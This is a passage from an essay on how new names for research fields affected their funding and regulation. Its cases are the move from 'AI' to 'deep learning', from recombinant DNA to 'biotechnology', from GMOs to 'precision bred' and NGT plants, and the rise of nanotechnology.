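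Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises three causes that the computer scientist James Hendler gave for this downturn. First, the American government had cut its funding in the 1970s, but the effects took five to ten years to appear because approved projects ran their course. Second, hardware became much cheaper, which upset the established order among research groups. Third, AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, although these were working in industry, in favour of topics where they had made less progress.

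If Hendler is right about the last point, the field damaged its own reputation by giving away credit for its successes. Wilson thinks language-processing researchers may have done something similar with spam filters, early search engines and software that reads printed text. Losing credit doesn't stop the research, but it makes the next request for money harder to justify, because the name "AI" stays attached to the unsolved problems.

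In 2005 John Markoff reported in the New York Times that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". This is good evidence of what people feared, but it doesn't show how many of them avoided the term, or whether those who did got more grants.

Several of the replacement names also came with real changes, so they were not purely relabelling. The University of Edinburgh merged its AI department with computer science and cognitive science when it created its School of Informatics in 1998. European Union programmes funded "cognitive systems", which combined robotics with research on perception. People who described their work as machine learning were increasingly using statistics and testing their programs on shared datasets. If funders were more willing to listen to them,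 better evidence could be the reason.

### How neural networks became "deep learning"

Geoffrey Hinton, a student of Longuet-Higgins at Edinburgh in the 1970s, left for the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain. He worked on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. The name "neural networks" also had a poor reputation, which a useful product was evidently not enough to repair. In a 2015 review in Nature, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton recalled that machine-learning researchers had largely abandoned neural networks in the late 1990s. Yet by the end of that decade, a network-based system that LeCun had helped develop was reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States.

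The phrase "deep learning" was not new either, as Rina Dechter had used it in 1986 for a different technique. It caught on among neural network researchers after 2006, when Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train networks with many layers. The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Bengio and two co-authors, says researchers used the term to emphasise that they could now train deeper networks. But "deep" also means profound, and Hinton noticed the advantage. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz reports that Hinton knew the name was a good one when an audience laughed at his remark that everyone else was doing "shallow learning". LeCun told the Toronto Star in 2015 that the group had been outcasts who couldn't get their papers published. Their isolation explains why a new name was attractive, though LeCun was not discussing the name.

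The same textbook contains one of the few counts of these names over time, a plot of how often "cybernetics" and "connectionism" or "neural networks" appeared in books scanned by Google. Use of "cybernetics" rose and fell first, followed by the other two terms. The textbook presents deep learning as the third wave of the same research. The count doesn't show whether people dropped a name because the research had stalled, or lost interest in the research because the name had gone out of fashion.

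The order of events suggests that the new phrase mattered less than money and results. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to support Hinton's group in 2004, before "deep learning" had caught on, through a programme with "neural computation" in its title. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a contest for programs that identify objects in photographs. Their network made errors on about 15% of the images, against 26% for the runner-up. Technology companies soon competed to hire people who could build such networks. The phrase may have helped the group's papers get a fair reading between 2004 and 2012, but a margin that large would have attracted attention whatever the method was called.

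### The return of "AI"

Within a few years companies wanted to use the older name again. In 2013 Facebook hired LeCun to run a laboratory called Facebook AI Research, and in 2018 Google renamed its research division Google AI. LeCun was wary of the excitement. In a 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, he objected to claims that deep learning works just like the brain, and blamed the earlier AI winters on researchers who had promised things they couldn't deliver.

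Later the relabelling reversed, and people began to call other digital technology AI. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, uses the phrase "Zeitgeist AI" for the habit of calling almost anything digital AI, from statistics to table reservation systems. The paper quotes a 2022 German report on public administration, which found that projects described as AI-based often used conventional software. According to Rehak, this happens because calling something AI now signals modernity.

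## Did calling recombinant DNA "biotechnology" ease its regulation?

In the mid-1970s American scientists and politicians argued about the safety of "recombinant DNA", DNA made by joining pieces from different sources in the laboratory. Ten years later companies were using the same technique under the name "biotechnology", and most of the restrictions on it had gone. The dates make it unlikely that the friendlier name helped to remove the restrictions on laboratory research, but whether it influenced the 1986 rules for products is less clear.

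### From a technique to containment

Scientists in the field were the first to worry about recombinant DNA. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, postponed work with DNA from a monkey tumour virus because a colleague feared that the DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1973 participants in the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting, voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study such hazards. They also voted narrowly to publish the request in *Science*, according to a history in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), written for Congress.

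The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) on July 26, 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed this moratorium, although many scientists protested.

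In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether recombinant DNA work could resume. Most thought it could, with safeguards. In their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recorded almost unanimous agreement that every experiment needed adequate containment, "both physical and biological".

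The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, issued guidelines on June 23, 1976, that applied the principle through two scales of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks and exit showers. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3, with higher levels requiring bacteria less able to survive outside the laboratory. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including any deliberate release of an organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment.

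The name "recombinant DNA" suited this approach. It refers to a molecule made in a laboratory, so the obvious danger is that the molecule will escape. The name also marked the limits of the guidelines, since the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that they covered only this one technique. Cell fusion, which joins whole cells, mixes more genetic material and also carries uncertain risks, but no federal body oversaw it or had assessed those risks. The guidelines also left out the long-term social consequences of genetic engineering, such as the possibility of altering human heredity.

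But the name was probably not the main reason for this narrow focus. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately set ethical questions aside, and the charter of the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee called it "a technical committee, established to look at a specific problem". The committee's first members came from molecular biology and related fields. Britain's advisory body, founded in 1976, was called the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. "Genetic manipulation" sounds broader and more sinister than "recombinant DNA", yet the British also sorted experiments into levels of laboratory containment.

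### Cambridge and Congress

Recombinant DNA alarmed the public despite its technical name. In June 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that the scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. The council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, later extended it, and appointed a review board of residents. In February 1977, on the board's advice, it passed an ordinance that allowed the work under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to say that none of the proposed federal, state and local legal controls became law.

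Time magazine's article on the dispute, *Doomsday*, was subtitled "Tinkering with Life". Still, the Cambridge council ended up regulating much the same thing as the NIH. People who had at first talked about monsters settled on laboratory rules, perhaps because the NIH guidelines gave them something definite to adopt or tighten.

The original guidelines bound only researchers whom the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing laws could not cover all recombinant DNA research, including research by private companies, and recommended a new law. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers introduced the main bills that year. The bills had stalled by the end of 1977, and in June 1978 Kennedy and five other senators acknowledged that Congress would probably not pass one.

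The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons why the bills failed. The NIH had given its advisory committee a wider role and more members from outside the field. Many scientists had come to think the risks were smaller than they had feared. Scientists also lobbied hard against the bills, especially Kennedy's, by circulating favourable findings, some still in draft.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, reported experiments suggesting that K-12, the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, posed no danger to people. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the alleged hazards of recombinant DNA research were unsubstantiated. Later that year Stanley Cohen's laboratory at Stanford circulated results suggesting that bacteria could recombine foreign DNA naturally, which would make the technique less novel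 than people had assumed.

This evidence was real but incomplete, and some of the people presenting it had an interest in the outcome. Most of the reassuring evidence concerned K-12, and the historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists and officials described the Falmouth conclusions more broadly than the discussion there justified. Cohen and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had both signed the 1974 letter. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (2025) describes how they applied for patents on the technique and how Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976 to make drugs with it. The people presenting the evidence did not need a new name for the technique to lobby, and they kept calling it recombinant DNA.

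### How the guidelines were loosened

The NIH published proposals to relax its recombinant DNA guidelines in September 1977 and adopted a revised version in December 1978. The new rules exempted some experiments, lowered the containment level for almost all the others and let local committees approve projects. They also gave the public more influence by requiring that outsiders fill a fifth of the seats on those committees.

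The government then had to decide whether companies must follow the guidelines. In May 1979 the advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to make them compulsory for institutions without NIH funding. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, continued with a voluntary scheme, which the NIH added to the guidelines in January 1980. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee appeared to approve industrial projects but had no power over them. In November 1980 the NIH ended federal registration and review for about 97% of permitted experiments.

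Fredrickson's views presumably mattered too. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he was convinced that the NIH committee was the only regulatory mechanism the research needed.

### An older word for a new industry

The word "biotechnology" was about sixty years old by then. Károly Ereky, a Hungarian engineer who served briefly as minister of nutrition in 1919, used it as the title of an article in 1918 and of a German book in 1919 on producing meat, fat and milk on large farms. The book sold several thousand copies within weeks. *The founding father of biotechnology* (Fári and Kralovánszky, 2006) says he wanted to end hunger by replacing peasant methods with modern machines and biochemistry. He was promoting an industrial programme and faced no public alarm about genes.

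*The zymotechnic roots of biotechnology*, by the historian Robert Bud, traces biotechnology back to "zymotechnology", the technology of fermentation, as in brewing. Around the First World War, people in zymotechnology began to think that its methods had much wider uses, and found that "biotechnology", or the German *Biotechnik*, expressed their ambitions better. They chose the name for its breadth, much as McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence".

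Before the late 1970s, "biotechnology" had several meanings, and few people who used the word meant gene splicing. In 1947 two engineers at the University of California used it for the study of how to fit machines to human beings. Fermentation engineers renamed their journal *Biotechnology and Bioengineering* in the early 1960s, and in 1974 a report for the West German government used *Biotechnologie* for a field of industrial policy centred on fermentation.

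In 1984 a newsletter from UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development organisation, wrongly said that people had coined "biotechnology" in the late 1970s, when new techniques in molecular biology attracted large investments. The mistake shows how far the word's newer meaning had displaced the older ones. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment had still defined biotechnology as any industrial process that uses biological systems, adding that some of these processes used genetically engineered microbes. Its study had "applied genetics" in the title but also referred to "the biotechnology industry".

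### Was the word meant to reassure people or to raise money?

Investors seem to have had more to do with the new meaning than regulators did. *History of 'biotechnology'* (Bud, 1989) cites a US trademark filed on December 3, 1979, which expired in July 1988. Histories of the industry credit Nelson Schneider, an analyst at the brokerage E. F. Hutton, with spreading the word "biotechnology" on Wall Street, and some attribute the trademark to Hutton. With one word for insulin, vaccines and new crops, a brokerage could sell them all as a single industry. European governments used the word for a similar purpose. In 1980, for instance, Britain's official Spinks report recommended biotechnology as a field for public investment.

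There is much less evidence that anyone adopted the word to calm the public. That motive is plausible because "genetic engineering" reminded people of altered humans and "recombinant DNA" reminded them of the recent dispute. Executives may have considered this advantage without writing it down. But Ereky, the Spinks report and UNIDO all used "biotechnology" to discuss production and investment.

The older terms did not deter investors either. Genentech's name is a contraction of "genetic engineering technology". When the company first sold shares to the public in October 1980, the price rose from $35 to $89 within about twenty minutes, although it had no genetically engineered drug on the market. The share sale made the new industry famous, and by the end of 1981 Americans had founded more than 80 such companies. Some of this excitement may have been due to patents, since the Supreme Court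 had ruled in June 1980 that a living microbe could be patented.

The word "biotechnology" didn't always sound safe. According to a summary of Bud's book *The Uses of Life*, people have seen biotechnology as distinctively benevolent at some times and particularly dangerous at others.

### The dates side by side

If the new name softened oversight, the main relaxations should have come after it spread.

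| Years | Oversight in the United States | Use of "biotechnology" |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–76 | Scientists observed a moratorium, and the NIH then issued strict guidelines | Mainly fermentation and biological engineering |
| 1977–78 | The federal bills failed, and the NIH lowered most containment levels | Much the same |
| 1979–80 | Califano chose voluntary rules for industry, and the NIH ended most federal review | Brokers and European governments promoted the word |
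| 1981–82 | The NIH simplified the guidelines but kept them binding on its grantees | Companies founded the Industrial Biotechnology Association |
| 1984 | A judge blocked a field test of engineered bacteria | Officials and journalists used the word routinely |
| 1986 | The White House divided oversight among existing agencies | The word appeared in the policy's title |

The bills had failed and the 1978 guidelines were in force before the word "biotechnology" was common outside fermentation engineering. The changes of 1980 overlapped with its spread, but they continued a policy that dated from 1977. Of the changes in the table, only those from 1981 onwards clearly came after the word had caught on. A yearly count of the two terms in newspapers and congressional hearings would test this more precisely, but the claim that the name eased regulation could hold only if the count showed that the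 word spread about three years earlier than assumed here.

Oversight also did not simply weaken once the new name was in use. In 1982 the NIH rejected a proposal from two prominent biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, to make its guidelines voluntary for everyone. In 1983 it approved a field test of bacteria engineered to protect crops from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in May 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because the NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. The outdoor trials began only in 1987. *The Biology Business*, a 1982 article, reports that the controversy over recombinant DNA was fading in 1979 but revived in 1980 as a debate about commercial use, so the industry that gave the word its new meaning also drew new objections.

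Several other causes fit the dates better than the name does. The reassuring evidence and the lobbying both came in 1977, just before the bills failed and the NIH relaxed its guidelines. The lack of accidents helped too. By early 1981 the authorities knew of three violations of the guidelines, none of which had endangered anyone. Others may have gone unreported, so this doesn't prove the research was safe, but one serious illness would have made it much harder to relax the guidelines. The effect of the evidence is hard to separate from that of the lobbying, because the lobbyists mainly circulated the evidence.

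Fear of foreign competition probably mattered more as companies moved towards products. While American rules prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus, two European groups gained about a year's head start. Some American drug companies also lost time because they had to build better containment facilities. The Office of Technology Assessment gives these examples but found little other information on whether the guidelines had put American companies at a disadvantage. Still, a few such cases could be persuasive in Congress.

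### The 1986 Coordinated Framework

By 1984 the question had changed from how to contain experiments to how to approve products. The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies 'flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines* (1986) reports that the industry, already facing high research costs and foreign rivals, had warned Washington about overlapping laws. The White House set up a working group in the spring of 1984 and published the result, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), on June 26, 1986.

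The framework created no new agency and proposed no new law. It left drugs and food to the Food and Drug Administration, plants and animals mostly to the Department of Agriculture, and microbial pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency. The intention was product-based regulation, in which the rules depend on what a thing is and does, rather than process-based regulation, in which they depend on how it was made. Under product-based regulation, a new drug from engineered bacteria goes through the same kind of approval as any other new drug. In *Biotechnology* (1986), its part of the framework, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration concluded that employers' general duty to protect workers and its own existing standards were together enough.

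In practice, regulation under the framework still depended partly on how a product was made. The framework required closer review of microbes that combined genetic material from different genera (groups of related species). Microbes whose genes all came from one genus were usually exempt if they did not cause disease. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, considered this exemption for outdoor releases the framework's most serious problem. She also objected to using laws written for finished products to govern scientific research. According to the Future of Life Institute, a 1992 update stated more clearly that agencies should judge the product, not the method.

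"Biotechnology" suited a product-based policy better than "recombinant DNA" did, because since Ereky it had generally referred to making useful things, while "recombinant DNA" refers to a laboratory method. The White House could also use the word to group vaccines, crops and microbes, which three agencies might otherwise have handled separately. On June 20, 1986, the White House said it expected biotechnology to become "a major industrial force" (Reagan Library, 1986), and a policy named for biotechnology was easy to present as support for an industry.

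But the choice has a simpler legal explanation. In 1977 federal agencies found that existing laws could not cover all recombinant DNA research. Laws on drugs, pesticides and pollution already applied to commercial products, however, so as early as 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment saw "a much more certain basis for regulation" of them. Once companies had products to sell, agencies could use their existing powers, which also appealed to an administration that disliked new regulation. Calling the field "biotechnology" also hid very little, since the same White House statement said plainly that the products came from genetic engineering.

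The word "biotechnology" may even have slightly undermined the principle that only the product matters in regulation. Under that principle, a vaccine and a frost-resistant crop have no particular reason to share a policy. Calling both "biotechnology" preserved the idea that products made with these methods belong together and may need special attention.

The European Community also used the word "biotechnology" but regulated the field differently. It funded research through its Biotechnology Action Programme from 1985, and in 1990 it adopted process-based laws on genetically modified organisms.

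## Can a new legal name free a technology from old rules?

European law has applied special rules to "genetically modified organisms" (GMOs) since 1990. In the 2020s England and the European Union each gave some of these organisms a new legal name and lighter rules. The United States chose the word "bioengineered" for a label on foods that most Americans knew as GMOs. Each time, legislators also defined the new term, and the definition explains most of the legal effect.

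### How European law defines a GMO

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced a 1990 directive on releasing GMOs into the environment. It defines a GMO as any organism, except a human being, whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally" through mating or natural recombination. This category is process-based because the words "in a way" refer to how the DNA changed.

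Under the directive's annexes, recombinant DNA methods count as genetic modification, but in vitro fertilisation does not. The directive lists mutagenesis as a technique of genetic modification but exempts the organisms it produces. In traditional mutagenesis, breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants. Reuters' *Top EU court* (2018) describes the use of radiation as a standard method since the 1950s.

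Every GMO needs a safety authorisation, food from it needs a label, and businesses along the supply chain must keep records of it.

Suppose a breeder wants wheat that lacks four particular nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, in one gene. The breeder can irradiate thousands of seeds, search the resulting plants for the deletion, and cross the right plant with ordinary wheat to remove most of its other mutations. The breeder can also use gene editing, in which an enzyme cuts the gene at a chosen place and the cell loses a few nucleotides while repairing the cut. Further crosses then remove any DNA added to make the enzyme. The same deletion can also arise by chance when a cell makes an error copying its DNA.

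Wheat that mutated by chance is not a GMO, while irradiated wheat is a GMO but is exempt from the rules. Until 2018, it was unclear whether the exemption also covered gene-edited wheat.

### The 2018 ruling

The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other associations challenged a French law that exempted plants made by mutagenesis in laboratory cultures from GMO rules. A French court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on July 25, 2018, in case C-528/16. It held that all organisms made by mutagenesis are GMOs, and that only those made by techniques with a long safety record are exempt. Organisms made by mutagenesis techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001, including gene-edited crops, fell under the full rules.

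The judges relied on the directive's precautionary purpose and on its preamble, which mentions conventional use and a long safety record. According to CIOPORA (2018), an association of plant breeders, the judges reasoned that altering DNA directly can have the same effects as introducing a foreign gene, so the risks might be similar. They added that the new techniques could produce new varieties much faster and in much larger numbers.

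The comparison with foreign genes is not very persuasive for the four-nucleotide deletion, because radiation could also produce it. The point about speed is stronger, because rare mistakes matter more if breeders release many more new plants. But that point applies to the technology as a whole, and it doesn't show that any particular edited plant is riskier than one with the same mutation produced by radiation.

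Many scientists were dismayed by the ruling, which some called "catastrophic" or "absurd" (EU Law Analysis, 2018). Stefan Jansson, a plant scientist who was growing a gene-edited cabbage, photographed it before and after the decision and remarked, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." The court had changed the practical consequences for the same plant, under the same legal name, by deciding what that name covered.

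### "Precision bred" organisms in England

Britain kept the European GMO rules when it left the EU, and England then began to loosen them. In 2022 ministers relaxed the rules for field trials of certain gene-edited plants, which they called "qualifying higher plants". The UK Parliament's *Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023* went further by creating a route to market for plants and animals that it called "precision bred".

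An organism qualifies if modern biotechnology has changed its genome and every resulting feature is stable and could have come from traditional processes. For plants, these processes include spontaneous mutation and mutagenesis, so the edited wheat qualifies. The Act takes its definition of modern biotechnology from the existing GMO regulations. Parliament therefore removed a group of organisms from the GMO category rather than identifying a separate technology.

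A breeder must notify the government before a field trial. To sell the organism, the breeder must get official confirmation that it is precision bred. An advisory committee has 90 days to report on whether it qualifies. Vertebrate animals also need an authorisation that takes their welfare into account.

The Act's definition of a precision bred plant does not require precision. Officials must decide whether traditional methods could have produced a feature, and under the Act they must ignore its location in the genome. A breeder could apparently insert a gene from a crossable relative at an unpredictable place, and the plant would still count as precision bred. The name therefore looks like strategic polysemy, since the public will hear a claim about accuracy that is not part of the legal test. But ministers may simply have had gene editing in mind, which is usually much more precise than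 using radiation to cause mutations.

The regulations for food and feed took effect on November 13, 2025, without requiring labels on precision bred food. The campaign group Beyond GM and three individuals challenged them in the High Court. In *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State* (2026), Mr Justice Johnson found on June 4 that ministers had made the regulations unlawfully. The farming minister, Daniel Zeichner, had not understood that the 2023 Act allowed him to require labelling and traceability throughout the food supply chain, and he might have chosen differently if he had.

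The judgment was about the minister's mistake, and it didn't establish that the food was unsafe or the name misleading. Solicitors Journal's *Beyond GM v Secretary of State* reports that the judge rejected another challenge partly because the disputed rule fitted scientific advice that these organisms pose no greater risk than traditionally bred ones.

Since then, according to the campaign group GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid*, a new minister has reconsidered the policy of no mandatory labels and kept it, and the claimants have brought a second case. The court left open whether to quash the regulations. Philip Case (2026), in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*, reported in October that it would return to this in November. A trade agreement with the EU adds to the uncertainty. Morrison (2026), in *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*, writes that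 England can keep its system until 2028, but its future after that is unclear.

### "New genomic techniques" in the European Union

The EU adopted its own exemption on June 17, 2026, in the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). "New genomic techniques" here means targeted mutagenesis and cisgenesis, the insertion of DNA that breeders could have introduced by crossing. The regulation covers plants but not animals or microbes. Plants with DNA from species they could not cross with remain under the old rules.

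The regulation divides NGT plants into two categories. Category 1 plants are those that legislators consider equivalent to conventional plants:

- Targeted mutagenesis may insert or substitute up to 20 nucleotides at a time, or delete any number. Each protein-coding sequence may contain at most three such changes, not counting changes in its non-coding parts.
- Cisgenesis may add longer stretches of DNA from the breeders' gene pool, provided that they do not interrupt the plant's own genes or that the resulting combination already occurs in that pool.
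- The total may not exceed 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets, so it can have more changes than barley, which has two.

Developers cannot use category 1 for plants designed to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide. The preamble says that herbicide-tolerant crops can encourage resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", yet wheat that acquired the same tolerance through radiation remains exempt from GMO law. The title of AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) is therefore slightly misleading, because the process still determines which plants officials examine, even though the product matters more than before.

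Officials check whether a plant meets the category 1 criteria without assessing its risk. Once they confirm that it does, the GMO rules no longer apply to it. The plant is listed in a public database, and its seed must carry the label "NGT-1" and an identification number, but food in shops needs no special label. Organic farmers may not use these plants. All other NGT plants fall into category 2 and still need authorisation and GMO labels, although the required risk assessment can vary with the plant.

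According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but applies only from July 17, 2028. The old GMO rules cover gene-edited plants until then, and the Commission still has to adopt the detailed rules for applications. In September 2026, GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* reported that a coalition including breeders, farmers and food businesses had asked the EU's courts to review the regulation.

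The table applies these rules to the wheat with the four-nucleotide deletion, assuming that it contains no foreign DNA and does not tolerate herbicides.

| How the deletion arose | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 17, 2028 | England under the 2023 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Not a GMO | Not a GMO | Not a GMO |
| Radiation | Exempt from GMO rules | Exempt from GMO rules | Exempt from GMO rules |
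| Gene editing | Full GMO rules | Category 1: GMO rules lifted, seed label required | Precision bred: GMO rules lifted, no food label required |

The EU regulation defines an NGT plant as "a genetically modified plant" and then removes the duties from category 1, so the exemption does not depend on denying that these plants are GMOs. An official summary by Defra, the British farming ministry, combines the rival terms. Its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) describes new genomic techniques as "modern precision breeding methods for generating genetically modified plants".

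### Do the new categories correct the law or hide the technology?

Supporters say the GMO category never corresponded to risk. The wheat example is their best evidence, since the old rules impose very different duties on plants that may have the same DNA. The category is also hard to enforce. The preamble to the EU regulation cites a 2023 report by European GMO laboratories, which found that when plants have identical DNA, tests cannot show how each one arose. Farm groups add that the change will help breeders develop better crops. The organisation Copa and Cogeca calls it a "landmark decision" in Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*.

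"Never" is probably too strong. A long record of safe use is some evidence about risk, and the old category also covers plants with genes from unrelated species, for which the EU still thinks a separate assessment is justified. The new criteria don't measure risk directly either. A plant with 21 changes is not necessarily more dangerous than one with 20, and a single deletion can matter a lot if it disables an important gene. Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of the reform, mocked similar limits in the Commission's 2023 proposal for making a plant "different, but equivalent". Supporters can reply that conventional breeding produces equally important changes without this kind of review. The two sides disagree about whether resemblance to conventional breeding is a good enough guide to safety, and the supporters seem to have the better argument for small changes such as the one in the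 wheat.

Opponents also object that buyers will not know what they are eating. They call the plants "new GMOs", as in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). Luigi Tozzi of the consumer group SAFE, quoted in AgNavigator, warned of "invisible and undetectable" plants without labelling or traceability. He is largely right about food in shops but wrong about seed, which will carry a label.

The complaint about information can be justified even if the food is safe. *High Court to hear challenge over changes to regulation*, by Beyond GM's lawyers, Leigh Day, refers to people who want to choose food according to their values. Businesses have a practical interest too. The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that without mandatory labels in England, organic producers and exporters have to rely on information that suppliers volunteer.

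But shoppers lack this information because of the exemptions, not the new names. If the EU and England had exempted the same food while still calling it genetically modified, it would also have no label in shops. A compulsory "precision bred" label would give shoppers at least some information.

The names may have had an effect earlier, by making the exemptions easier to pass. "Precision breeding" sounds better than "exempt genetic modification". A flattering name may not have been essential, since EU legislators passed a similar exemption under a fairly technical name and kept the words "genetically modified" in the definition. But they took almost three years from the Commission's proposal, and the politics were different, so the comparison can't show how much the English name helped.

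### "Bioengineered" food in the United States

American law is a better case for studying the word itself, because shoppers can see it on the package. In July 2016, weeks after Vermont began requiring labels on food "produced with genetic engineering", Congress passed a national disclosure law that overrode Vermont's. The Department of Agriculture issued its rules in 2018 and made compliance compulsory from January 2022. Companies that disclose in words must use the term "bioengineered", but they may use a symbol or an electronic link instead.

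The standard covers food containing genetic material modified with recombinant DNA techniques, if the modification could not have come from conventional breeding or nature, so the edited wheat would probably need no disclosure. Restaurants and very small manufacturers are exempt, and milk or meat does not count as bioengineered just because the animal ate bioengineered feed. The department also excluded refined foods, such as many oils and sugars, if tests could not detect modified DNA in them. The standard is meant to inform buyers, not to control safety as the Coordinated Framework does.

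Critics said that shoppers who had spent years looking for "GMO" might not recognise "bioengineered", and that an electronic link would be useless to people without a suitable phone or connection. The department could answer that Congress had used "bioengineered" in the statute, and that the word covered a narrower set of foods than many people meant by "GMO". Both arguments have some merit, because a label's wording is of little use unless people understand it and get roughly the right idea of what the label covers.

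The retailer Natural Grocers, the Center for Food Safety and others sued. In 2022 a federal judge in California accepted the word "bioengineered" but found fault with the rules on electronic disclosure. In October 2025 an appeals court also left the word in place, but held that the department had been wrong to exclude refined foods just because tests could not detect modified DNA, since the DNA might still be present. A bottle of oil could have lacked a disclosure because of how the rules defined bioengineered food, regardless of which word they required. If the department extends the standard to such products, many more packages will carry the word, and shoppers' understanding of it will matter more.

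## How did one word win nanotechnology its money?

The word "nanotechnology" has meant very accurate machining, machines that would build things atom by atom, and research on almost anything between 1 and 100 nanometres in size. The US government adopted the third and broadest meaning in 2000. It counts nearly $47 billion in nanotechnology spending since 2001, including the president's request for 2026. The name probably helped agencies raise some of this money, but the total also includes work they could have funded under other names.

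### Three meanings of nanotechnology

The physicist Richard Jones lists several candidates for the field's origin, including Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture, Norio Taniguchi's coining of the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 and Eric Drexler's 1986 book. Feynman talked about arranging atoms one by one but did not use the word. Jones's blog post *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative* cites research by Chris Toumey, who found that people attached great significance to the lecture only in retrospect.

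Taniguchi, a Japanese engineer, used "nanotechnology" to mean machining and finishing materials to an accuracy of about a nanometre, a billionth of a metre. His definition was about the precision of the process, so the finished object could be any size.

Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous with *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would hold other molecules in position and bond them in a chosen order. Assemblers could in principle build a great range of products, including more assemblers, so Drexler expected them to make manufacturing extremely cheap. The article *Nano a Gigantic Label* (2003) credits him with coining the word, although Taniguchi had used it twelve years before Drexler's book.

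The National Nanotechnology Initiative defines nanotechnology as understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where unusual properties make new applications possible. Gold particles of about 20 nanometres, for example, look red in water. The size limit is fairly easy to check, but people can disagree about whether a property is unusual enough.

| Example | Taniguchi (1974) | Drexler (1986) | US initiative (2000) |
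|---|---|---|---|
| A large lens polished to within a nanometre of its intended shape | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Sunscreen that is clear because its particles are so small | No | No | Yes |
| A computer chip with 65-nanometre features | Probably | No | Yes |
| A molecular machine that bonds atoms in a chosen order | Probably | Yes | Yes, if anyone could build it |

The official definition did not exclude Drexler's machines, which would have been well within the size range. Drexler did not insist on his own definition either. In 2003 the journalist Howard Lovy reported on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, that Drexler thought Intel's 65-nanometre chips qualified as nanotechnology. He only wanted people to understand that they were using the word in a new way.

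### What the budget figures count

Officials who already ran research programmes started the National Nanotechnology Initiative. In November 1996, staff from several agencies began meeting to discuss their research on very small structures, and by August 1999 they had drafted a plan for a joint initiative. President Clinton put it in his budget for the 2001 fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) notes that federal agencies had by then supported such research for over a decade.

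The officials added a common name and a very large promise. According to *The larger world of nano* in Physics Today, they called nanotechnology the "next industrial revolution" and compared its likely social effects to those of running water and electricity. No single project in chemistry or electronics could have supported such a claim.

The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service up to 2015 and then from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

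| Fiscal year | Total, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 464 |
| 2003 | 760 |
| 2005 | 1,200 |
| 2010 | 1,913 |
| 2015 | 1,488 (estimate) |
| 2024 | 2,248 |
| 2025 | 2,122 (estimate) |
| 2026 | 1,449 (request) |

These figures aren't adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by more than 40% between 2010 and 2024, so the 2024 total bought less than the 2010 total.

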